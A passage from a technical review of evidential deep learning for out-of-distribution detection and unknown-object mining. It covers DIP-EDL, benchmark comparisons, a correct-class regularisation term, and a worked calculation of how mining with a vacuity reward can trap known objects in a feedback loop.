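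Carlotti and colleagues conclude that ordinary evidential learning mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Their remedy, DIP-EDL, replaces the constant $\nu$ with an estimate of how many training samples lie near the input:

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + n\,\hat d(x)\,\hat\eta_k(x)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the training set, $\hat d(x)$ is the estimated density of training inputs at $x$, and $\hat\eta_k(x)$ is the class probability from an ordinary classifier. Suppose there are three classes, and $n\,\hat d(x)$ is 200 for a typical horse and 0.5 for a zebra. The horse then has a vacuity of 0.015 and the zebra has a vacuity of 0.86, even if the classifier gives the zebra a 0.99 probability of being a horse. The researchers prove that the output converges to the true class probabilities as the training set grows, provided that both estimates converge to their true values.

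They tested the method on digits, CIFAR-10 and spectra from a telescope survey. For CIFAR-10, they estimated density from the classifier's internal features, using Gaussian distributions. The table gives averages over four runs. Re-EDL is a later variant of the 2018 method. A deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers |
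|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network, 2018 | 75.4% | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Posterior Network | 81.7% | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Re-EDL | 89.4% | 0.860 | 0.910 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 0.907 | 0.963 |
| DIP-EDL | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.966 |

The comparison with the 2018 method is lopsided, because that method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. Some of its poor OOD detection must come from training that went badly. The result against the ensemble is more impressive, since DIP-EDL needs only one pass through one network. On the telescope data, where the classifier was trained on galaxies and quasars, with stars as the unknown class, the ensemble scored 0.743, DIP-EDL 0.679, and the 2018 method 0.493, about chance.

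An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows that DIP-EDL detects OOD inputs purely by the density of their features. With the density estimate but no classifier, AUROC was 0.900 against CIFAR-100 and 0.969 against house numbers, exactly as in the full method. With the classifier but no density estimate, both values were about 0.50. This second result follows from the formula. Class probabilities sum to one, so without the density every input has the same total evidence and vacuity cannot rank inputs. We can therefore infer little from it about ordinary evidential networks, whose total evidence can vary.

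A detector could rank region proposals by density in the same way. It would have to estimate density from known objects alone, because unlabelled objects common in the background would otherwise raise the density around themselves. It would still miss a zebra whose features fall inside the horse cluster.

### Evidential models in wider comparisons

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used *probly*, their Python package for uncertainty estimation, to compare evidential models with many other methods under common conditions. For the ImageNet tests, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with each method. For CIFAR-10, they trained a smaller network from scratch. They scored each input by the method's own measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is vacuity for the two evidential models.

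The table shows AUROC averaged over three runs. "Near" datasets contain images similar to the known classes, and "far" datasets contain less similar ones. The credal wrapper turns the predictions of a ten-network ensemble into a range of probabilities for each class.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
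| Evidential network, 2018 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

Hofman and colleagues describe the evidential models as "among the worst performers" on ImageNet. This is clearly true of the Posterior Network, which came last of 24 methods on both the near and far datasets. The 2018 method came 18th on the near datasets and 19th on the far ones. On the near datasets for CIFAR-10, it was in the middle, at 14th of 27. But it did worse than the ordinary classifier on both the near and far datasets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so switching to evidential outputs did not help in any of these tests.

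The benchmark compares whole methods, and an evidential network differs from the ordinary one in both its loss and its score. Comparing vacuity with the largest class probability on the same trained network would isolate the effect of the score. On ImageNet, the evidential network was also worse at detecting its own misclassifications. Settings matter too, and the final weight of the penalty on wrong-class evidence was 1 on CIFAR-10 but 0.01 on ImageNet.

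The active-learning results suggest that some evidential networks had failed to learn their known classes. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over the labelling rounds was 62.2% for the evidential network and 79.4% for an ordinary network that selected samples for labelling at random. On a dataset of capital letters, the figures were 17.7% and 93.4%. Poor sample selection alone could hardly explain a gap that large, since both networks began with 1,000 randomly chosen labelled samples.

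The learning freeze that Pandey and colleagues described in December 2025 could explain such failures. They also prove that the usual penalty on wrong-class evidence can push samples into this state but cannot bring them out. Their generalised regularised evidential models add a term for the correct class's logit $z_y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cor}} = -\frac{K}{S}\, z_y \quad \text{if } z_y < 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

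The vacuity $K/S$ acts as a fixed weight, so the term pushes a sample without evidence towards its own class at full strength, and pushes less as evidence accumulates. On CIFAR-100 with the full penalty, adding the term raised accuracy from 34.3% to about 70%.

Pandey and colleagues also tested OOD detection, using a large pretrained image network adapted to CIFAR-100 with five labelled images per class, and images of house numbers as the OOD inputs. The added term raised AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882 when the penalty had a weight of 1, and gave smaller gains at a weight of 100. But the test scored inputs by one minus the largest class probability, not by vacuity. In the same five-image setting, with exponential evidence, accuracy rose from 49% to 77%. A network that recognises its known classes better will usually give them higher probabilities, which is enough to separate them from house numbers.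 The result therefore shows that the term repairs training, but not whether vacuity now measures ignorance.

The results are compatible. Part of the weakness Hofman and colleagues measured may be a training failure that the added term could correct. The fixed target would remain, because the term switches off once the correct logit reaches zero. With exponential evidence, a logit of zero gives one unit of evidence, well below the target for a clear image unless $\nu$ is very small.

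### How mining can repeat its own mistakes

An uncertainty score that mixes ambiguity with ignorance selects hard examples of known classes. If the loss then removes the evidence for these examples, the detector can mine them again, producing the feedback described earlier.

A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a detector has four outputs and mines a badly lit horse that has $e$ units of evidence for "horse" and none for anything else. The ordinary loss for its label is $\log S - \log \alpha_y$, and the loss for mined samples is the vacuity reward, $-wK/S$, with weight $w$. Assuming exponential evidence, the two gradients on the "horse" logit are

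$$\text{upward: } \frac{3e}{(1+e)(4+e)}, \qquad \text{downward: } \frac{4we}{(4+e)^2}$$

They cancel when $e = (12-4w)/(4w-3)$. If the detector keeps mining this horse, its evidence therefore settles at a level that depends on the weight:

| Weight of the vacuity reward | Evidence for "horse" | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | Grows without limit | Falls to 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
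| 3 or more | 0 | 1 |

Horses that the detector does not mine keep gaining evidence, so the mined horse stays near the top of the ranking. One early mistake can start this loop. A small weight prevents it but also weakens the effect on genuine unknown objects.

The loop is hard to leave once evidence is low. At 0.01 units, the upward push from the label is about 40 times weaker than at one unit. Even if other samples displaced the horse from the selection, it would recover only slowly, and with ReLU and negative logits its own label would not help it recover at all. With a weight of 2 or 3, the correct-evidence term of Pandey and colleagues would raise the horse's evidence to only one unit before switching off, which leaves a vacuity of 0.8.

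This is a calculation about one sample in isolation, not an observation from a trained detector. In practice, the horse shares features with many others, whose labels also raise its evidence. The loop also depends on a loss that removes evidence, but most detectors that mine region proposals add evidence for an unknown output. In those detectors, the mistake teaches the unknown output to respond to badly lit horses. FOOD showed no sign of such damage to its few-shot classes, although it mined by energy and changed other parts of the detector at the same time.

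### Is a useful ranking enough?

One could reply to all these objections that mining uses only the ranking of the candidates, not their uncertainty values. If unknown objects still rank above known ones, it doesn't matter that vacuity is too high everywhere or depends on an arbitrary $\lambda$.

This reply settles the complaint about scale but answers the one about the fixed target less well, because the candidates for mining are themselves training samples. The overlap rule labels an unannotated zebra "background" every time it appears, so the ordinary loss treats it the same way as a patch of grass. With the losses that Shen and colleagues analyse, a perfectly fitted detector would give the zebra and the grass the same vacuity, so mining could not rank one above the other. Under the 2018 loss, both vacuities would fall to zero.

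Under the 2018 loss, only candidates with conflicting labels would keep a high vacuity. In detection, these include boxes that cover about half of a known object, since a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as a horse and an almost identical one at 0.49 counts as background. Mining would increasingly select such boxes as the detector improved. This fits Han and colleagues' observation that OpenDet classifies poorly placed boxes around known objects as unknown, although OpenDet is not an evidential detector.

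Any useful ranking must therefore come from imperfect fitting. Unknown objects may be rare and varied, so the detector may learn to classify them as background more slowly than it learns to do so for grass. The ranking would then be most informative in the middle of training, when the outputs are no longer arbitrary but the detector has not yet fitted everything. Real detectors do not reach a perfect fit. In the evidential detector of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, checking background proposals for high vacuity after training still improved the detection of unknown objects.

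Mining uses only the top of the ranking, which can be poor even if the ranking is useful on average. Suppose a detector has 1,000 candidate boxes, ten of which contain unknown objects, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If AUROC is 0.743, the value for the 2018 method on the far ImageNet datasets, the ten highest-ranked boxes contain about 0.8 unknown objects on average. At an AUROC of 0.90, they contain about 2.7. Ten boxes chosen at random would contain 0.1. At 0.743, unknown objects are roughly eight times as common in the selection as in the pool, but more than nine out of ten selected boxes still contain none. The 0.743 was measured on images that the network never trained on, so the value for a detector's own proposals could be higher or lower.

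Whether such a selection is good enough depends on the loss. OpenDet deliberately mines uncertain known objects, and its loss does not push down the labelled class, so selecting a hard-to-classify horse does little harm. A loss that removes evidence needs a selection with far fewer known objects. Even with a loss like OpenDet's, evidential mining in Wu and colleagues' comparison matched the gradient score on recall but did worse on confusions with known classes.
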